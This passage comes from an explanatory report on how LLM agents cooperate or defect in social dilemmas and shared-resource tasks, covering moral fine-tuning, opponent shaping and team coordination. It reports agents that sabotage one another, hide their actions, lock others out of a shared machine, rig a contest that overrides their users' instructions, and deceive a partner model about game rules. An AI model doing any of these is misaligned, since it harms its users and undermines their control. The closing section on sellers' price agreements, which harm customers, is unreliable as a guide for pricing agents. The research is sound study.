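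| Persona | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | 67% | 44% |
| **Cooperative** | 62% | 38% |
| **Neutral or none** | 56% | 18% |
| **Selfish** | 41% | 5% |
| **Competitive** | 34% | 3% |

The personas worked as intended, even though every prompt also included the goal of earning money. In two earlier versions of GPT-3.5, the altruistic persona cooperated less with partners that defected, but in the November 2023 version it cooperated at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner. At 75%, it would average 0.75 a round against a permanent defector, which would average 6. The cooperative persona distinguished more between partners, but it cooperated about as much with a permanent defector as with a partner that defected first and then copied the persona's moves.

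GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models follow instructions more closely, which can make them easier to exploit. When Pal and colleagues told five models to be saints, for example, four cooperated unconditionally. A moral context without such a direct instruction can have too little effect. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated dilemmas with an explicit moral context and found that they often failed to act on it, particularly when doing so lowered their payoffs. A persona also lasts only as long as the owner keeps it in the prompt.

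### Moral rewards

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the disposition no longer depends on the prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with rewards based on two moral theories. Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone, and deontological ethics judges it by whether it respects a duty, here the duty not to defect against a partner who has just cooperated.

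The table gives the formulas, where ξ is the penalty for breaking that duty. The last two columns show which move each formula favours in a single round with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Training | Reward in each round | If the partner just cooperated | If the partner just defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Own payoff | Defect | Defect |
| **Utilitarian** | Own payoff + partner's payoff | Cooperate | Cooperate |
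| **Deontological** | −ξ for breaking the duty, otherwise 0 | Cooperate | Either |
| **Selfish with a duty** | Own payoff, minus ξ for breaking the duty | Cooperate if ξ is above 2 | Defect |

The utilitarian reward favours cooperation even with a permanent defector. The pure duty does not specify how the agent should treat a defector. Only the combined reward favours something like Tit for Tat, because the penalty for exploiting a cooperator outweighs the gain of 2 from doing so, but does not apply when the agent retaliates. A developer's choice of moral theory therefore partly determines how exploitable the agent will be.

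Tennant and colleagues also trained agents first on the selfish reward and then on a moral one. The moral training made them unlearn the selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies carried over to four two-player games that the agents had not trained on.

It is uncertain how far this transfer would extend. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the new games were so similar to the training game, and the training so long, that the results cannot establish general moral learning. An agent might have learned to favour one of two moves, or to copy a partner's move, without learning anything about welfare or duty. Testing the agent in a game where the familiar cooperative move harms both players, or on a task with no fixed list of moves, would help distinguish moral learning from these habits. *MoralReason* also objects that this kind of training rewards only the final choice, not the reasoning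 behind it, so it is hard to tell what the model has learned.

Lu and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They calculated what a selfish player and a partly universalising player would each choose in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trained GPT-4o on those choices. This avoids long trial and error, but the examples again came from a single kind of game.

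### Training that anticipates a partner's learning

Developers usually train an agent as if everyone it deals with were a fixed part of its surroundings. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the partner is learning too. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. In all three games, every model ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models had cooperated more before training, so training removed a disposition they already had.

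One of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each requests a number of coins. If they request more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

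If both players are honest and the one with the winning hand always takes all ten coins, that player gets 100 and the other gets 0. The players win equally often, so each averages 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, and each averages 27.5. The selfishly trained agents averaged exactly this, telling each other the truth about their hands and then asking for all ten coins.

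Piche and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to reward each agent for the sum of both payoffs, the same formula as the utilitarian reward. The other was to adapt Advantage Alignment, a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), to language models. Advantage Alignment is a form of opponent shaping, which trains an agent to take account of how its own behaviour affects what the other player learns.

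For each move, let *u* be how much better the agent did than expected and *v* how much better its partner did. These quantities are called advantages. Let *S* be the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting most. Leaving out some discounting, Advantage Alignment makes the move more or less likely in proportion to

*u* + β*Sv*,

where the developer chooses β, a positive number. Suppose β is 1 and a move costs the agent 1 but gains its partner 3. If the agent has recently done well, with *S* = 2, the result is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and training encourages the generous move. If it has done badly, with *S* = −2, the result is −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, and training discourages it. Adding the two payoffs together would give −1 + 3 = 2 in both cases.

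An agent that cares about others gives their payoffs a positive weight however they behave. Under Advantage Alignment, the weight turns negative when the agent has been doing badly. The agent uses its partner's payoff to reward or punish the partner, and still aims to do well for itself. Other kinds of opponent shaping can be openly exploitative. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the shaping agents exploited their co-players in every game and against every type of opponent tested.

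### Against defectors and cooperators

The difference between caring and reciprocity was clearest when the agents from Trust-and-Split met selfishly trained ones. The table gives average payoffs per round over eight training runs with Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Agent trained on | With its own kind | Against a selfish agent | What the selfish agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
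| **Sum of both payoffs** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained on the sum did best together, but selfish agents exploited them heavily. Agents trained by Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but lost very little to defectors. In a game of dividing hats, books and balls, unconditional cooperators scored 68.3 to the defectors' 141.7, while agents trained by Advantage Alignment scored 82.0 to the defectors' 86.5. Prompting an untrained model to play something like Tit for Tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce equally robust cooperation in the other two games.

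Piche and colleagues then trained new selfish agents to beat a fixed opponent. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it after about 50 training steps, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. The agent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it more.

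When the trained agents played Trust-and-Split with agents that maximised the sum of both players' payoffs, they got 44.9 and their partners got 37.1. Their users might welcome this, but generosity did not protect their partners. An agent that also cared about its partner's payoff would have less reason to take advantage of it.

The method is also unreliable so far. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. The same settings failed in all three runs on another model, Olmo 3 7B, which began to produce garbled answers. Training requires access to the other agent's rewards, which competing companies may refuse to share, although the finished agent can play without them. All the games had two players, so the results provide little evidence about large groups.

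### Reasoning and generosity

Developers rarely train models on social dilemmas, but training for other purposes may still affect cooperation. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the most studied case. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared them with models that answer directly, using a one-round public goods game in which groups of four shared double their total contributions.

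| Developer | Cooperation when answering directly | Cooperation when reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o, 96% | o1, 20% |
| **Google** | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 2% |
| **DeepSeek** | V3, 23% | R1, 0% |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, 93% |

Most of these pairs differ in more than whether the model reasons, since developers train reasoning models differently. The comparison within Claude 3.7 Sonnet is cleaner, and reasoning made little difference there. However, when Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason through 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, which already favored not cooperating.

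A selfish player also does best by defecting in a single round, so these results may show better calculation rather than a change of values. The reasoning models had a stronger incentive to cooperate when groups of four played ten rounds. All-o1 groups still cooperated only about 20% of the time and earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o. But the models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, not that they would play again.

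In mixed groups, o1 free-rode on GPT-4o's contributions and so earned more. GPT-4o gradually contributed less, while o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation settled below 50%.

### Joining a group that can punish

A group might protect its contributors by punishing free-riders, if its members are willing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model choose between two public goods groups in each of 15 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and its group multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Only one group let members reward or punish each other, by spending a token to give another member one token or take away three.

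| Model | Joined the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 98% | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 98% | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 59% | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| **o1-mini (reasoning)** | 28% | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| **o1-preview (reasoning)** | 48% | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| **o3-mini, low effort (reasoning)** | 43% | 9.3 | 43.7 |
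| **o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning)** | 100% | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, high effort (reasoning)** | 70% | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The reasoning models contributed less and earned about 41 tokens a round on average, while the other models earned about 45.5. Three of the five reasoning set-ups joined the group with sanctions less than half the time, but o3-mini at medium effort always joined it. The reasoning set-up that earned the most joined only 43% of the time and the one that earned the least joined 70% of the time, so avoiding sanctions does not explain the low earnings.

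Punishment may explain part of this. Each punishment removes four tokens from the group, one from the punisher and three from the offender, while a reward only moves a token from one member to another. At high effort, o3-mini had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model, and it earned less than the 40 tokens each agent would have had if nobody had contributed. This setting and o1-preview were each run only once, so neither result is firm. The evidence that these models contributed less is stronger than the evidence about how sanctions affected them.

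### Reciprocity in newer models

All of those reasoning models date from 2024 or early 2025. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. Before each game, the model learned whether its partner's reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown, and after each round it saw the partner's facial expression. How much the models cooperated depended mainly on the partner's reputation and on whether its strategy was generous or extortionate. Facial expressions affected cooperation less consistently.

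de Melo and colleagues included a control called the harmony game, in which cooperating pays a player more whatever its partner does. The newer reasoning models almost always cooperated in it, unlike the older models that answered directly. This counts against the idea that reasoning makes models greedy in general. A better explanation is that reasoning makes them more sensitive to what cooperation will earn, which leads to defection in a single round and often to cooperation when partners can respond. The finding by Tewolde and colleagues that recent models mostly defect without a cooperation mechanism fits this too.

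*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also reports results for two newer models with reasoning turned on and off. Across a set of social dilemmas, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time with or without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it. Reasoning alone therefore cannot explain the much larger differences between models, whose cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

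Many of the cooperative models were reciprocators rather than altruists. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and under 5% after its partner had defected. Gemini 3 Pro did much the same, but in games with a known length of ten rounds, its cooperation fell from over 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. The study interprets this as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not have reasoned backward from the last round. The study also tested these leading models only against fixed strategies, once in each condition.

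A disposition seen in one setting may not appear in another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than any other model in the game with optional sanctions, and Pal and colleagues found that it played a forgiving version of Tit for Tat. In this larger study, it cooperated only 14% of the time after a partner cooperated and 22% after a partner defected.

### Which cooperators would owners keep?

Owners who choose agents by their earnings may drop a cooperative model even if its training holds. Users did this to GPT-4o in CoopEval's simulation without a mechanism. The Trust-and-Split payoffs allow a similar calculation for trained dispositions. Suppose some owners use agents trained on the sum of both payoffs and the rest use selfish agents. If a fraction *p* of an agent's partners are of the first kind, its average payoff is

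- 49.9*p* + 17.5(1 − *p*) if it maximises the sum
- 50.6*p* + 27.5(1 − *p*) if it is selfish

The selfish agent earns more at every value of *p*. Even when everyone else's agent is cooperative, an owner gains slightly by switching to a selfish one, so selection pressure would gradually remove agents that cooperate unconditionally.

This changes if the agents cooperate conditionally. Cooperative agents trained with Advantage Alignment average 41.6*p* + 26.2(1 − *p*), while selfish agents average 30.0*p* + 27.5(1 − *p*), so the cooperative agents earn more once *p* is above about 10%. In a population made up entirely of these cooperative agents, no owner would gain by switching to a selfish agent, which would get 30.0 instead of 41.6, or to an agent that maximises the sum, which would get 37.1.

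A population of selfish agents is also stable, because a lone reciprocator in it gets 26.2, while a selfish agent gets 27.5. Like Tit for Tat players among defectors, reciprocating agents would need to arrive as a group. The calculation also uses averages from a few training runs that varied widely, and it assumes that partners meet repeatedly and see each other's moves.

An agent can also become less cooperative without its owner choosing that, because developers replace their models. In the same comparison of models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6%. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company would need to retest its agent's cooperation after each upgrade.

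### Further training

Reinforcement learning can overwrite either a selfish disposition or a cooperative one. Tennant and colleagues replaced a selfish strategy with a moral one, and Piche and colleagues turned models that began with some willingness to cooperate into greedy players. In their main experiments, Tennant and colleagues did not follow moral training with training for payoff, which would be the most important test of whether a moral disposition lasts. Piche and colleagues started with models that had ordinary safety and conversational training, which may be easier to overwrite than training aimed specifically at social dilemmas.

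The partners in later training may matter as much as the reward. Piche and colleagues found that selfishly trained agents became greedy when their training partners were copies of themselves, but learned to cooperate when the partners were fixed reciprocators. A developer who needs to train a cooperative model further on its own success could therefore include partners that reward cooperation and punish defection. Cooperating would then serve the model's own success during training, although the model might still stop cooperating when it later met partners that never retaliate.

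## What happens when each agent serves its own user

Many owners will want an agent that just does what they ask, rather than an altruist or a reciprocator. Two such agents both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, however faithfully they serve their owners. Groups of agents with separate users have also done badly in recent experiments, but often for reasons that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out.

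### Measuring control and cooperation separately

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each principal leaves every decision to its own agent. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents, based on their own objectives, and another for the principals. Control fails when an agent does not act in line with its principal's preferences, and cooperation fails when the agents work badly together. Either failure can come from differing objectives or from a lack of ability, so the paper defines four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

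| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How much of the payoff within its reach an agent gets, given what the others do |
| **Cooperation** | How closely the agents' preferences match one another's | How far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards their best average payoff |

Doubling all of someone's payoffs, or adding 10 to each, does not change what that person prefers. Sourbut and colleagues therefore put everyone's payoffs on a common scale before comparing them. If *û* stands for a principal's rescaled payoffs across all outcomes and *u* for its agent's, their alignment is

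1 − ½‖*û* − *u*‖,

where the bars mean the distance between the two. The result is 1 if principal and agent have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. Collective alignment uses the same kind of distance, between each agent's payoffs and those of the group as a whole.

If every agent responds perfectly to the others, the worst they can do is the equilibrium with the lowest average payoff. Collective capability is then the share of the gap between that payoff and the best possible average that the agents are sure to close. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 1 in the only equilibrium and 3 in the best outcome. Two faithful agents that both defect therefore score 0 on collective capability, even though they score 1 on both measures of control.

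Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the difference with two self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger. Each car can take the motorway or a beachfront road, and they delay each other if they choose the same one. The table gives the payoffs to car 1 and car 2, then to their passengers.

| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the motorway** | Cars 3, 3; passengers 2, 3 | Cars 6, 2; passengers 3, 3 |
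| **Car 1 takes the beachfront** | Cars 2, 6; passengers 4, 6 | Cars 0, 0; passengers 3, 0 |

Each car scores higher on its own objective by taking the motorway, whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers average 2.5. Car 1's passenger would rather take the beachfront when car 2 is on the motorway. Making car 1 faithful to its passenger would therefore raise the average to 5 without any agreement between the cars.

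Better cooperation between the unfaithful cars might not fix it. They can raise their own average from 3 to 4 by taking different roads, but that average is the same whichever car takes which road. If car 1 takes the motorway, the passengers average only 3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each user controls their agent perfectly, but the agents don't cooperate, which can lose almost all of the available payoff. With payoffs of 100, 99.5, 0.5 and 0, two faithful agents each get 0.5 instead of 99.5. The undercutting in the quality game described earlier causes a similar loss, even though the agents' preferences there nearly coincide.

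Sourbut and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible:

principals' loss ≤ loss from misaligned agents + *r* × (the agents' own loss) + remainder.

The agents' own loss comes from individual mistakes and failures to cooperate, and *r* converts it into the principals' units. The remainder can be positive even if every agent is faithful and they cooperate perfectly. Suppose two agents must choose between a deal worth 4 to user A and 1 to user B, and another worth 2 to A and 4 to B. The second has the higher total, 6 instead of 5. If A's agent doubles all of A's values, it still ranks the deals as A does, but the agents' total becomes 9 for the first deal and 8 for the second, so agents that maximise their combined score will choose the first.

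Sourbut and colleagues simulated random games, holding three of the measures at 0.9 and varying the fourth. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. Random payoff tables may not resemble the situations real agents face, and the measures are hard to estimate outside a simulation. For instance, watching agents only in a group does not reveal how well each would do alone.

### Conflicts of interest and coordination failures

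Agents may cooperate badly because of a conflict of interest or a coordination failure. In a conflict of interest, at least one agent could do better for its user by departing from the outcome that is best for the group, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination failure, the agents do not reach a good outcome, even though none of them would gain by departing from it.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an almost pure case of coordination failure. Nine agents each had one job to finish and one round left. Server A could take six jobs and server B could take two. Server A had recently failed, and an official report still listed it as unavailable, but the agents saw a record of a request that had just succeeded there. In all 24 groups that ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and knew that such a recovery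 would last, all nine agents chose server A, so six jobs finished and server B went unused.

No agent was serving its user well. Each had a 6 in 9 chance at A, but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to B. If seven had chosen A and two B, all eight places would have filled and nobody would have gained by switching. The payoffs already favoured spreading out, so a penalty was unnecessary. More concern for others would not have been enough either, because the agents had identical instructions. If all nine had decided to leave A to the others, they would all have gone to B, and only two jobs would have finished.

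Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without telling it what the number was for. When the numbers within a group differed, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more and finished more jobs. Overall, the agents chose each server about as often as when they all had the same number, but they no longer all made the same choice at once.

More information can also make crowding worse. In a version with no server failure, Ezaki and colleagues showed 16 agents running on GPT-6 Luna how many requests each server had just received. All 16 chose server A first, the ten that A rejected all moved to server B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. The jobs finished sooner when the agents could not see these counts.

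### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested a sharper conflict in August 2026. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each of several Claude models.

Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and hid what they were doing, and some locked the others out of the shared machine. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

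- force, where one agent shut the others out
- passivity, where all but one gave up
- truce, where all the agents agreed on a way to stop
- no settlement

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a person to step in.

The rules were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models. This is good evidence that changes to a model can settle conflicts that its users' instructions create. It is weaker evidence that more capable models are more peaceful, because agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out first and only later reversed this and made a truce. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out tasks and willingness to get along with others are separate qualities.

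Better rules might have prevented much of the fighting. The agents had enough access to shut one another out, and nobody had told them who was in charge of the program or what to do if their instructions conflicted. A company could give one agent control of the program, or require agents to stop and ask when they find someone else changing the same files. Anthropic did not compare such rules with a change of model.

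A truce can also fail the users. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version of the program would win. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, cooperation improved in a way that reduced control. The users might have been content with the result, but the agents made the decision for them.

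### Agents that defect at the same time

Anthropic also had identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply lowered their rewards. Anthropic doesn't give the payoffs, but with the usual ones, an agent that plans to exploit a cooperative partner expects to get 5. If its partner is a copy with the same plan, both get 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

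Unlike the case of the crowded servers, this is a conflict of interest, because an agent that defected alone would have gained. But the agents also predicted poorly. In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, several models cooperated when told that their partner was very similar to them. Anthropic's agents really were alike and could talk to one another, but they apparently made no use of this.

The same uniformity appeared in harmless choices. In one early experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave their copies of the code the same name. Uniformity can also help agents cooperate against outsiders, as when Anthropic's competing sellers matched one another's prices.

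### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Most shared resources cause milder conflicts than the rewritten program did, because users can compromise. Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent for a whole group, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios across four settings, including the shared computing budget described earlier. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when team members could communicate, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

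| Setting | One agent for everyone (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | One agent each (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers sharing a computing budget** | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| **Programmers sharing test machines before a release** | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| **Urgent patients seeking appointments at a full clinic** | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a particular request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

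These results show that separate agents can leave the group worse off. A user may still prefer having their own, because the best use of a scarce budget can leave some people with nothing, and a coordinator won't favor them. Part of the coordinator's advantage comes from better information, since it receives everyone's requests directly.

#### The shared budget

Paliskara and colleagues improved results in every setting, but with different fixes. For the computing budget, they added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams of every size did better with a lead, whether the lead controlled all the jobs or only gave advice that users had told their agents to follow. Leads told to rank jobs by value for money beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen.

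A lead helps because dividing a budget evenly can waste it. Suppose four jobs each need 100 units and the budget is 200. An even split gives each job 50 units and finishes none of them, while giving 100 units to each of two jobs finishes both. Someone has to choose those two, and an agent that serves one user has no authority to choose and little reason to give up its own user's job.

Consideration for others did not solve this. Agents on Opus 5 never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, and they spread results across users more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did, but their teams still reached only 30% of the best outcome. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models interfered with others' jobs about four to seven times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. This is only a correlation, and users whose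 jobs were removed would probably object, but it suggests that considerate agents can fail to make hard choices between users' jobs.

#### The release and the clinic

In one software release scenario, four changes needed 130 minutes of testing and only 105 were available. The best plan was to drop the least urgent change, but the agents had no shared sense of priority and handled changes in whatever order they could get them through. Adding a lead without further guidance lowered Opus 5 from 65% to 38% of the best outcome and Sonnet 5 from 55% to 44%. Telling the agents the release manager's order of priority raised Opus 5 to 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 reached 95% when its agents were also told which change to drop. The coordinator reached 79%, but it had to work out the priorities itself, so these scores do not show that informed teams are better than an equally informed coordinator.

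At the clinic, an agent had to move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient, then find the displaced patient another time. Many agents were too timid. Those on Sonnet 5 often offered an urgent patient a waiting list or self-care advice, and those on Opus 5 tended to book a later day. Explicitly telling agents to book a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. The group did better when each agent pushed harder for its own patient, because the clinic's procedure protected displaced patients.

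#### The group order

The personal assistants often confirmed group orders before reading waiting messages from other agents. In 94% to 99% of confirmed team orders, the request had been sent to the confirming agent, but it had reached the text the agent was working from in only 47% to 67%. Letting only a lead confirm orders did not help. A check that blocked confirmation until the agent had read its messages worked better.

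| Previously failed episodes, run again | Opus 5 honoured the request | Sonnet 5 honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 46% | 30% |
| **Only a lead can confirm** | 47% | 29% |
| **Agent must read its messages first** | 73% | 62% |

The unread-message check is a rule, but it works by informing the agent and doesn't change the reward for cooperating. A selfish agent could still read the request and ignore it. In the original episodes, agents that received the request honoured it only 56% to 68% of the time.

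A lead or a compulsory check also needs someone who can impose it. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may have neither a lead nor a compulsory check.

### When responsibility is spread too thin

Teams with a single shared goal also have these failures, so separate loyalties can't be the cause of all of them. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents on 12 tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause.

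In one of their tasks, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, and the budget was $100,000. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

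Software written by teams usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A second task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in another team.

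Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. After adjusting for differences between models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing as well reduced the difference to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically explained 84% of the original difference.

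That figure probably overstates the certainty. An AI model labelled the behaviours after being told how each run had turned out, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model, Opus 4.7.

The attempted remedies are stronger evidence, because Srinivasan and colleagues changed the teams and measured the results. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help in the sepsis task either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the software, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought every model's sepsis results back to about the level of a single agent, and did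 nearly as well in the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

This result is awkward for direct alignment. The agents already had a shared goal and their developer's safety training, but reminding them all to care about safety was not enough. They needed to know whose job it was to act. But the safety lead could do that job only because the model was willing to put safety first once it had the authority. A lead with bad aims would have had the same power over the software. All five models were versions of Claude, so other developers' models may respond differently.

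### Rules, dispositions or skill

A useful test of these results is whether agents with one shared goal would still fail. If they would, changing payoffs or making agents care more about others is unlikely to be the main remedy.

| Failure | Would it remain if the agents shared one goal? | Remedy with the best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **All agents choose the same server** | Yes | Give each agent a different number |
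| **Agents confirm an order with messages unread** | Yes | Block confirmation until they read them |
| **A team neglects the safety of its software** | Yes, and it did | Name a safety lead and write a specification |
| **Agents fight over a program** | No | Use a model that seeks a truce |
| **Identical agents defect together** | No | None tested in this experiment |
| **Agents waste a shared budget** | Partly | Appoint a lead that ranks jobs by value |

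Agents may gain some of the skill they lack as models improve. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that those every agent knew favoured the wrong option. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for other models, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. But progress is uneven. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a game together, several newer models avoided clashes mainly by rarely editing one another's code. Making one agent the chief executive made little difference, so a hierarchy does not make up for an unclear task.

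The main evidence for better dispositions is the fight over the program, where no rule was in place and changing the model changed the outcome. These experiments give less support to incentive design in the strict sense, because few of them changed what an agent or its user would gain by cooperating. Most of the successful rules assigned authority or supplied information. They worked on agents that were mostly willing to follow them, but a determined free-rider might refuse.

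Better coordination could also expose conflicts of interest. Before the software release, tests ran in the order that agents requested them, and every good plan dropped one user's change. An agent that understood this and served only that user would rush to request its tests first. Telling it the correct order of priority would give it a reason to hurry, so the release manager would need either a way to enforce the order or something to offer the user who had to wait, such as first place in the next release.

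## Cooperation at other people's expense, and who enforces the rules

In most of the games described so far, such as the prisoner's dilemma, players can gain by cooperating without harming anyone outside the group. But when the players are competing sellers, much of what they gain by cooperating comes from their customers. Retaliation and enforceable agreements can help sellers cooperate as effectively as they help the users of a shared service.

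### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose agents A and B set prices for two shops that sell the same item, which costs each shop £10. Every morning each agent chooses a price of £15 or £12. Eight customers a day are willing to pay £15, and another four will pay up to £13.50. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The table shows each shop's daily profit, with A's first.

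| | B charges £15 | B charges £12 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges £15** | £20, £20 | £0, £24 |
| **A charges £12** | £24, £0 | £12, £12 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging £15 is the cooperative move. Each shop earns more by charging £12 whatever the other does, so on a single day both would charge £12. If they compete every day, each can respond to a price cut by charging £12 from then on. The high price is then stable if the chance of another day's trading is at least (24 − 20)/(24 − 12), or one-third. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the threshold is one-half.

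At £15, the two shops together earn £16 a day more than at £12. Eight customers pay £3 more each, and four others go without an item they valued at £13.50, so each of them loses the £1.50 they would have gained by buying it at £12. The customers lose £30 in all, nearly twice what the shops gain.

The high price is harder to sustain with more shops, because each has a smaller share of the customers while a price cut still wins all of them. With *n* shops, the threshold is (3*n* − 5)/(3*n* − 3), which is 2/3 for three shops and about 0.9 for eight. Agents that change prices many times a day can be almost certain of another round, so even eight could meet the threshold.

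The contracts that helped language models cooperate would also help a cartel. Suppose two shops agreed that either one would pay the other £13 if it charged £12 instead of £15. Each shop would then do better by charging £15, whatever the other charged. A platform that enforced every agreement its visitors signed would enforce this one too.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

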